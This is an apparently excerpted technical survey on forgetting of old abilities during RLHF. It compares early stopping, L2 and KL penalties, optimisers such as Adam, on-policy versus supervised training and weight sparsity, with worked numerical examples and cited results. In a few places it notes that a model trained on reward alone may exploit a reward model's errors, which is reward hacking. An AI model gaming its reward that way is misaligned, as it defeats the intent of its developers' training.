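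Early stopping still closely approximates the penalty. When the penalty strength λ is set to 1/t, where t is the training time, early stopping moves the model at least as far as the penalty does in every direction, and at most 30% further. This implies that the error in the estimated coefficients is at most 1.69 times the error under the penalty, however long training lasts. If each method uses its best setting, the average error of early stopping is at most 1.22 times that of the penalty. In a simulation with 500 observations and 1,000 features, the two methods differed by only 0.4% at their best settings.

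These results are about error in learning one task from noisy data. They don't show that the two methods forget equally at the same reward. In the second table, the L2 penalty causes about 50% more forgetting than early stopping when F = (1, 10).

Ali and colleagues also prove a result that explains this difference. Every step of gradient descent lands exactly on the solution of a problem with a squared penalty, but the penalty has a separate strength for each direction:

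h / [ (1 − ηh)^(−t) − 1 ]

After four steps in the example, the penalty strengths are 0.067 for the steep weight and 0.44 for the shallow one. Early stopping therefore works like elastic weight consolidation with penalty strengths taken from the reward task instead of the old task. It protects the shallow weight 6.6 times as strongly because reward depends little on it, regardless of how much the old task does. This helps when the old task depends more on the shallow weight, as with F = (1, 10), and does harm when it depends more on the steep one, as with F = (10, 1).

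### What changes in RLHF

RLHF on a language model does not meet most of the conditions behind these formulas. The loss is not quadratic, so its curvature changes as the weights move. The directions that affect reward and those that affect old abilities also combine many weights, and the two sets need not line up as they do in the example.

Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, show that early stopping and an L2 penalty can be paired to give loosely similar updates for any smooth, bowl-shaped loss. The ratio of the two updates' lengths is between 0.585 and 3.415, and their directions differ by at most 45 degrees. Even two updates of the same length could have very different effects on an old task if they point 45 degrees apart.

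Early stopping and an L2 penalty can differ more in logistic regression, which learns to sort examples into two classes. If the model has enough weights to classify every training example correctly, the loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so training increases them without limit. Wu and colleagues find that in this setting the distance between the early-stopping and L2 solutions shrinks to zero in one commonly studied case, but can become infinite in the worst case. DPO's loss has the same logistic form. If a model can rank every preference pair correctly, training may have no finite optimum, and so no equivalent of the point (1, 1) in the example.

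Stopping early can resemble an explicit penalty even in a network with several layers. *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* (2026) reports that, in a very simple two-layer network, stopping at a given training error produced nearly the same error in the learned coefficients as an explicit penalty called Q_k. But this network computes a linear function, unlike a language model.

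The optimiser makes a larger difference. Allerbo (2023), in *Fast Robust Kernel Regression through Sign Gradient Descent with Early Stopping*, compares three training methods on a form of regression and finds that stopping each one early resembles a different penalty:

- **Gradient descent** resembles an L2 penalty. With tiny steps and λ = 1/t, the two solutions differ by at most about 20% of the length of the unpenalised solution. Adding momentum only makes the run count as longer.
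- **Coordinate descent**, which changes one coefficient at a time, resembles an L1 penalty.
- **Sign gradient descent**, which moves every coefficient by the same amount and uses only the sign of its gradient, resembles a penalty on the largest coefficient.

Adam, which Allerbo does not discuss, divides each weight's gradient by its usual size, so its steps are often closer to sign descent than to gradient descent. Under sign descent, both weights in the example move at the same speed. When the new loss has fallen to 0.035, they are at (0.75, 0.75), the same point that averaging reaches. With F = (1, 10), forgetting there is 3.07, five times as much as under plain gradient descent at the same reward. Under Adam, early stopping may therefore do much less to protect weights that hardly affect reward. The effect is probably weaker in a real network, because the steep and shallow directions are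 mixtures of weights and Adam evens out step sizes only for individual weights.

Adam can also move weights that don't affect reward. Training on small batches makes each gradient noisy. If a weight's gradient is only noise, Adam scales the noise up to steps of ordinary size, and the weight drifts randomly. The early-stopping formula gives no movement for such a weight, because h is zero. A penalty on distance from the starting weights pulls the weight back, whereas early stopping only limits how long it can drift.

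Finally, RSF and PPO keep training on new responses from the current model, so the optimum keeps shifting. This means we can't say the model has covered 94% of the distance to a fixed point, and the number of steps is a poor guide to how far it will have gone. An L2 penalty keeps pulling toward the same θ0, but the balance between its pull and the reward's pull shifts as the responses change. The formulas remain useful for understanding what each method tends to protect, but not for choosing t or λ.

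### When both tasks gain

The trade-off depends on θ0 already being at a minimum of the old loss. For some abilities it isn't, so alignment training can improve them.

Suppose that the old task would be best served at (0.5, 0) instead of at θ0, with F = (1, 1). Both tasks then gain from moving the steep weight, up to a point. With gradient descent at η = 0.5, the old loss changes as follows:

| | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 4 steps | After 5 steps | Full training |
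|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in old loss | −0.124 | −0.089 | −0.012 | +0.010 | +0.500 |

The old ability improves at first and then declines, while reward rises throughout. Lin and colleagues saw this pattern for common sense during RSF. Translation and reading comprehension fell from the beginning, as they would if θ0 were already close to the best point for them.

Such gains could come from the early-layer features that Lin and colleagues think both tasks share. Some methods use the gradient of the old loss to try to find changes that don't hurt old abilities. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) project the gradients of safety training so that, to a first approximation, each update leaves general abilities unchanged.

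When training improves both tasks, more restraint can reduce both gains. In the last example, an L2 penalty with λ = 9 holds the model near (0.1, 0.01), which leaves 0.45 of the new loss and lowers the old loss by 0.045. Weakening the penalty to λ = 1 leaves only 0.17 of the new loss and lowers the old loss by 0.121. An engineer who tests old abilities at only one penalty strength can't tell whether a weaker penalty would improve both tasks, but a second run with a weaker penalty would show it.

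## Is distance between weights the right thing to limit?

Users see a model's outputs, not its weights, and the two can change by very different amounts. A penalty on distance from the starting weights discourages every change to them, including changes that affect no response. Limiting the change in outputs instead might therefore protect old abilities while giving up less reward.

### Equal distances, unequal effects

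Take a model with two weights, w₁ and w₂, that chooses between two replies to every prompt. It gives the first reply a probability of σ(z), where σ is the sigmoid function. On prompts from the alignment data, z = w₁w₂. On translation prompts, which the alignment data lack, z = w₁. Both weights start at 1, so the first reply starts with a probability of 0.73 on either kind of prompt. Here are two changes of equal length:

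| New weights | L2 distance | KL on alignment prompts | KL on translation prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.5) | 1.12 | 0 | 0.067 |
| (1, 2.12) | 1.12 | 0.080 | 0 |

An L2 penalty is the same for both changes, even though the first affects only translation and the second affects only the replies to alignment prompts. The first has no effect on alignment prompts because doubling one weight and halving the other cancels out there. Real networks contain many weights that multiply each other in this way. For example, doubling LoRA's matrix A and halving its matrix B leaves their product unchanged.

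KL divergence on the alignment prompts works no better in this example, because it penalizes the harmless change but not the harmful one. Only KL divergence on translation prompts identifies the harmful change, and computing that divergence requires translation prompts.

Elastic weight consolidation is meant to limit this second kind of KL divergence by penalizing changes to the weights. For small changes, the KL divergence on old data is roughly half the sum of each weight's squared change multiplied by its Fisher information. The approximation gets worse as the weights move further.

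### What the KL penalty measures

The KL penalty used in RLHF needs no pre-training data, only θ0, the alignment prompts and the current model's responses to them. It is the term with β in InstructGPT's objective, and training code often estimates it token by token, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. If the current model gives a token a probability of 0.8 and θ0 gave it 0.4, the penalty for that token is about β ln 2, or 0.69β. The textbook's reason for the penalty is that a model trained on reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors, so any protection of old abilities is a side benefit.

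The KL penalty doesn't measure changes on prompts that are missing from the alignment data. If those data are English conversations, training never compares the new model with the original on a French sentence. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) makes this objection to the standard penalty in GRPO, which prevents forgetting only when the new data are close enough to the old. The paper also proves that KL divergence, measured on an earlier task's own prompts and partial responses, limits the loss of reward on that task. So the guarantee depends on old data, which people without the pre-training text don't have.

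A second gap is that the standard penalty, reverse KL, does little to discourage lost variety. It averages over responses that the current model writes, so a reply the model has stopped giving adds nothing to it. Suppose θ0 gives two replies with equal probability. As θ shifts all its probability to the first, reverse KL rises only to ln 2, or about 0.69. Forward KL, which averages over the responses θ0 would write, grows without limit as the second reply disappears.

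### How well does the penalty work?

Lin and colleagues tested penalty coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 in PPO on OpenLLaMA-3B. Stronger penalties prevented only part of the loss in reading comprehension, and model averaging gave a much better trade-off. Larger coefficients also led to a lower final reward between 0.05 and 0.3.

Training collapsed when the penalty coefficient was below 0.05, so there was no sound run without a penalty for comparison. The test measures the effect of raising the coefficient from 0.05 to 0.2, but it can't show how much forgetting a coefficient of 0.05 had already prevented.

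*Retaining by Doing* compares GRPO with a penalty coefficient of 0.05 and GRPO with no penalty, using Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The models were trained on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown. The penalty made little difference to the balance between new and old abilities, except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions. This exception matters somewhat because instruction following is the closest of the three tasks to alignment training.

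*Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) also reports that the standard penalty has only a modest effect in models that learn a series of visual tasks. In the experiment with Korean text, a strong enough penalty stopped nearly all forgetting, but it also stopped nearly all learning.

### Which measure predicts forgetting?

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under any training method. This required hundreds of runs, which would have taken too much compute with language models, so the main comparison uses a small image classifier. They pre-trained it on 500 pictures of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing, then trained it only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit was a correct answer for an even digit, and likewise for odd, so the classifier could label a 4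 as an 8 and still be correct. Many different sets of output probabilities can therefore reach perfect accuracy.

Forgetting was the loss of accuracy on clothing. The team varied the learning rate, schedule and length of training to get about 500 results per method, including checkpoints from partway through. They then fitted a quadratic curve relating each measure to forgetting:

| Measure of change | Share of variation in forgetting explained |
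|---|---|
| Forward KL | 96% |
| Reverse KL | 93% |
| Total variation between outputs | 80% |
| L2 distance between outputs | 56% |
| L1 distance between weights | 34% |
| Fisher-weighted L2 distance between weights | 58% |
| Spectral norm of the weight change | 58% |
| L1 distance between internal activations | 52% |
| L2 distance between internal activations | 55% |

(Total variation is half the summed differences in probability. The spectral norm is the largest singular value.)

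All the output measures used only digit pictures, which came from the new task. The Fisher weighting used pictures from the old task and still explained far less than either KL measure. Some models forgot little despite large weight changes, and others forgot a lot after small ones. The list doesn't include plain L2 distance, which L2-SP limits.

This is the most direct evidence against limiting weight distance, but the classifier may make KL divergence look better than it should. Its two tasks share the same ten output units, so a change in its answers about digits could easily change its answers about clothing. A change in how a language model chats need not affect its translation in the same way. The link was weaker in the team's language models, and the team compared KL divergence with weight distance only in the classifier.

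A penalty on distance can reduce forgetting within any one setting even if distance is a poor predictor of forgetting across runs with different methods and settings. L2 penalties reduced forgetting in most of the tests described earlier.

The link between KL divergence and forgetting looks looser in *Retaining by Doing*. These three results come from the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Training | New task | Forward KL | Points lost on other tasks |
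|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, on θ0's own correct responses | MMLU | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| Supervised, on a larger model's responses | IFEval | 47.8 | 6.2 |
| GRPO | Countdown | 34.9 | 0.9 |

The KL figures may not be comparable across tasks, because longer responses can accumulate more divergence, and each figure comes from only 100 examples. But an engineer who set a KL budget on one task and used it on another would face the same problem. A larger KL can also accompany a smaller loss in performance within a single task. In supervised training on MMLU, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model lost 34.6 points at a KL of 39.3 and 28.9 points at a KL of 48.4.

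*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (May 2026) trained the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as Shenfeld and colleagues on scientific questions. Reinforcement learning again led to less forgetting, though the model learned the new task more slowly. Output KL alone did not fully predict the forgetting. The paper proposes, as a further explanation, that reinforcement learning does less damage to circuits, the groups of attention heads that work together on a task. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) builds its theory on the KL relationship but assumes that relationship, so it adds no independent support.

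### Why a model forgets less when it learns from its own responses

Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning in at least two ways. The model learns from responses it has just written, and training usually makes its wrong responses less likely. To separate the two, Shenfeld and colleagues trained models on chemistry questions with four methods:

| | Learns from right responses only | Also pushes down wrong responses |
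|---|---|---|
| **Model's own current responses** | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| **Fixed responses from elsewhere** | Supervised fine-tuning | SimPO |

The two methods in the top row kept old abilities better and moved less in KL for the same accuracy. The two in the bottom row behaved similarly to each other. So the source of the responses matters, but lowering the probability of wrong answers seems not to. SimPO is related to DPO and both learn from fixed pairs, so DPO on an old dataset may have the same problem.

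A small example shows why the source of the training answers matters. Suppose a question has three right answers. θ0 gives them probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and gives the remaining 0.4 to wrong answers. Idealised reinforcement learning removes the wrong answers and scales up the probabilities of the right ones in proportion, to 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17. The KL divergence from θ0 is then −ln 0.6, or 0.51, the lowest possible for a model that always answers correctly. If the model instead learns from a supervised dataset that always gives the third answer, it also ends up always right, but its KL divergence from θ0 is −ln 0.1, or 2.30.

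Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training, the family that includes GRPO, ends at the always-correct model closest to the starting model in reverse KL. The proof covers rewards of 0 or 1 and a class of models simpler than neural networks. In their classifier, forward KL predicted forgetting slightly better than reverse KL did.

They then trained a classifier with supervised learning, using digit labels chosen to be as close to the starting model's outputs as perfect accuracy allowed. It forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. So supervised training can also protect old abilities if its examples stay close to what the model already does.

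The difference was large in bigger models too. In *Retaining by Doing*, supervised training used responses from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and GRPO used the model's own. Each cell gives the points gained on the new task, then the average points lost on other tasks, which included two tests of safety:

| Model and method | IFEval | MMLU | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 25.2 / 27.8 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.5 / 36.4 |
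| Llama-3.1-8B, GRPO | 18.4 / 3.4 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, supervised | 24.2 / 5.6 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 10.4 / 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 17.0 / 0.2 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

The responses do not have to be completely fresh. Supervised training on correct responses caused little or no forgetting when the model rewrote them at the start of each pass, but severe forgetting when θ0 wrote them all before training began.

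In a further test, supervised training on the responses from a whole GRPO run caused only slightly more forgetting than GRPO itself. Lin and colleagues tested penalties and LoRA in a similar way, so the result suggests that their procedure added little forgetting of its own, although the rewards were different.

On-policy training also has limits. *Retaining by Doing* simulates a new task as a bell curve, and the model has to move part of its probability onto that curve. As the curve moved further from the model's starting position, reinforcement learning began to erase old behaviour too.

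### Does this carry over to a learned reward model?

Both studies used rewards that only check whether a response is correct. Half of the explanation also applies to PPO and RSF, because they too learn from the model's recent responses. The other half assumes that every right answer earns the same reward, so training has nothing left to change once the wrong answers are gone. That half may not apply when a reward model gives the scores, because it rarely gives two different responses exactly the same one.

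In the same example, a reward model might instead score the three correct answers 0.9, 0.8 and 1.0, and the wrong ones 0. Each round of the idealised training multiplies every answer's probability by its score, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. After 50 rounds, the third answer has a probability of 98% and the KL divergence has reached 2.2, almost as high as under supervised training. The model still learned only from its own responses, but one answer now has the highest score, whereas before several were equally good.

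A KL penalty provides a stopping point. The best possible model under the penalty gives each response a probability proportional to

p0 × exp(r/β)

where r is the reward. At β = 0.1, the three answers end at 0.46, 0.11 and 0.42, and the KL divergence is 0.74. The penalty may therefore matter more in RLHF than the experiments with checkable answers suggest. One invented question can't show how much more.

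The available measurements also give reason for caution. Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence kept growing when they ran PPO against a learned reward without a penalty. In Lin and colleagues' RSF runs, the model wrote new responses in every round, much as it did with the method that caused little forgetting in *Retaining by Doing*, but it still got worse at translation and reading comprehension. Possible reasons are the learned reward, the older and weaker model, the number of rounds, and a reading score that falls when answers get wordier. Training one model on the same prompts with both kinds of reward would help separate these causes.

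### Do most weights stay where they were?

If on-policy training barely moves the weights, a penalty on their movement has little effect. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models from before and after reinforcement learning, in which they included DPO. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were unchanged, compared with only 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning. The weights that reinforcement learning changed were spread over nearly all the matrices. Even a small percentage is a lot of weights in absolute terms, since 5% of a 7-billion-parameter model is 350 million.

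Again, the data mattered more than the algorithm:

| Training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|
| Supervised, on the model's own selected responses | 91.2% |
| The same, repeated in rounds | 69.4% |
| DPO after supervised training on similar data | 81.4% |
| DPO without that preparation | 6.8–7.7% |

A KL penalty hardly affected the count. GRPO left 69.8% of weights unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it.

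The result is weaker evidence about which weights matter than it seems. Shenfeld and colleagues trace the unchanged weights to bfloat16, a number format that stores about two to three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring values in this format are about 0.00012 apart. If the training code stores weights only in this format, a step of 0.000001 is rounded away every time, so the weight never changes. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained in a more precise format, the models performed identically and the sparsity disappeared. Mukherjee and colleagues also counted differences of up to 0.00001 as no change, though in bfloat16 this affects only weights smaller than about 0.002.

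So reinforcement learning probably moves most weights a little rather than a few weights a lot. It still differs from supervised training, which left far fewer weights unchanged. But this difference doesn't support the L1 penalty in particular, because the changes of exactly zero come largely from rounding.

Reinforcement learning also does not by itself limit weight changes to a low rank, as LoRA does. In the published models that Mukherjee and colleagues compared, the weight changes had more than 99% of the highest possible rank. Since Thinking Machines found that rank-one LoRA could learn as much as full fine-tuning, the extra rank may serve little purpose. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may preserve old abilities because it changes fewer weights, but their comparison did not measure forgetting.

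### The case for and against KL limits

A KL limit doesn't penalize weight changes that don't affect the model's responses, and an engineer can monitor the KL divergence during training. The limit also provides a stopping point for training against a learned reward. Apart from the fact that it doesn't measure changes on unseen prompts, the main criticism is that it lowers the reward the model achieves.

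*Model Soup for Better RLHF* (Chegini, Kazemi et al., 2024) argues that penalising KL divergence from a single starting model confines PPO to a narrow region and keeps it from finding better responses. Its method, SALSA, averages the weights of two separately trained supervised models and penalises KL divergence from that average, which lets the model move further in KL. The paper reports that SALSA consistently beat PPO with Llama-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B on MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and UltraFeedback. These results support the claim about exploration, but the benchmarks measure the quality of responses to users, so a model could do well on them and still have become worse at translation.

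*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, ICLR 2026) points out that standard RLHF restrains the model in two ways. The KL penalty keeps it close to θ0 to discourage it from exploiting the reward model, and PPO's limit on each update keeps it close to its current state to make training stable. Once the model has moved far from θ0, the two restraints pull it towards different points. The paper replaces both with one weighted supervised loss and reports better alignment and a simpler implementation. The method targets reward hacking and instability, so these gains don't show whether it also reduces forgetting.

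A tight KL limit may even make alignment easier to undo. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) varied the limit during safety training, within a range that preserved helpfulness. Models that moved further from the starting model kept a higher safety reward after later fine-tuning on something else. Staying close to the starting model protects its existing abilities, but safety training is meant to add new behavior.

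Weight limits still have one advantage over KL limits, in that they apply whatever the prompt. In the two-weight example, an L2 penalty discourages the change that harms translation, while the KL penalty on alignment prompts doesn't affect it. An engineer can also use both, as in the PPO experiment on biographies, which combined LoRA with a KL penalty.

### How much forgetting is left to prevent?

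Models lose very little of their existing abilities when trained on-policy with checkable rewards. The largest average loss under GRPO in the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models was 3.4 points, and the other five runs lost 0.2 points or less. Early stopping, a weight penalty or LoRA could prevent only a fraction of that loss, and each might reduce what the model learns. But these figures are averages over a handful of benchmarks, so there could be a larger loss in some untested ability.

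A model trained with a learned reward model may still lose several points. In the biography experiment, the fully fine-tuned PPO model lost 5.2 points of factual accuracy, even though it was trained on its own responses with a KL penalty. OpenLLaMA-3B and InstructGPT also lost abilities under on-policy training. DPO on a fixed dataset lacks the protection of fresh responses, and in the runs by Kim and colleagues it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores by more than five points on average.
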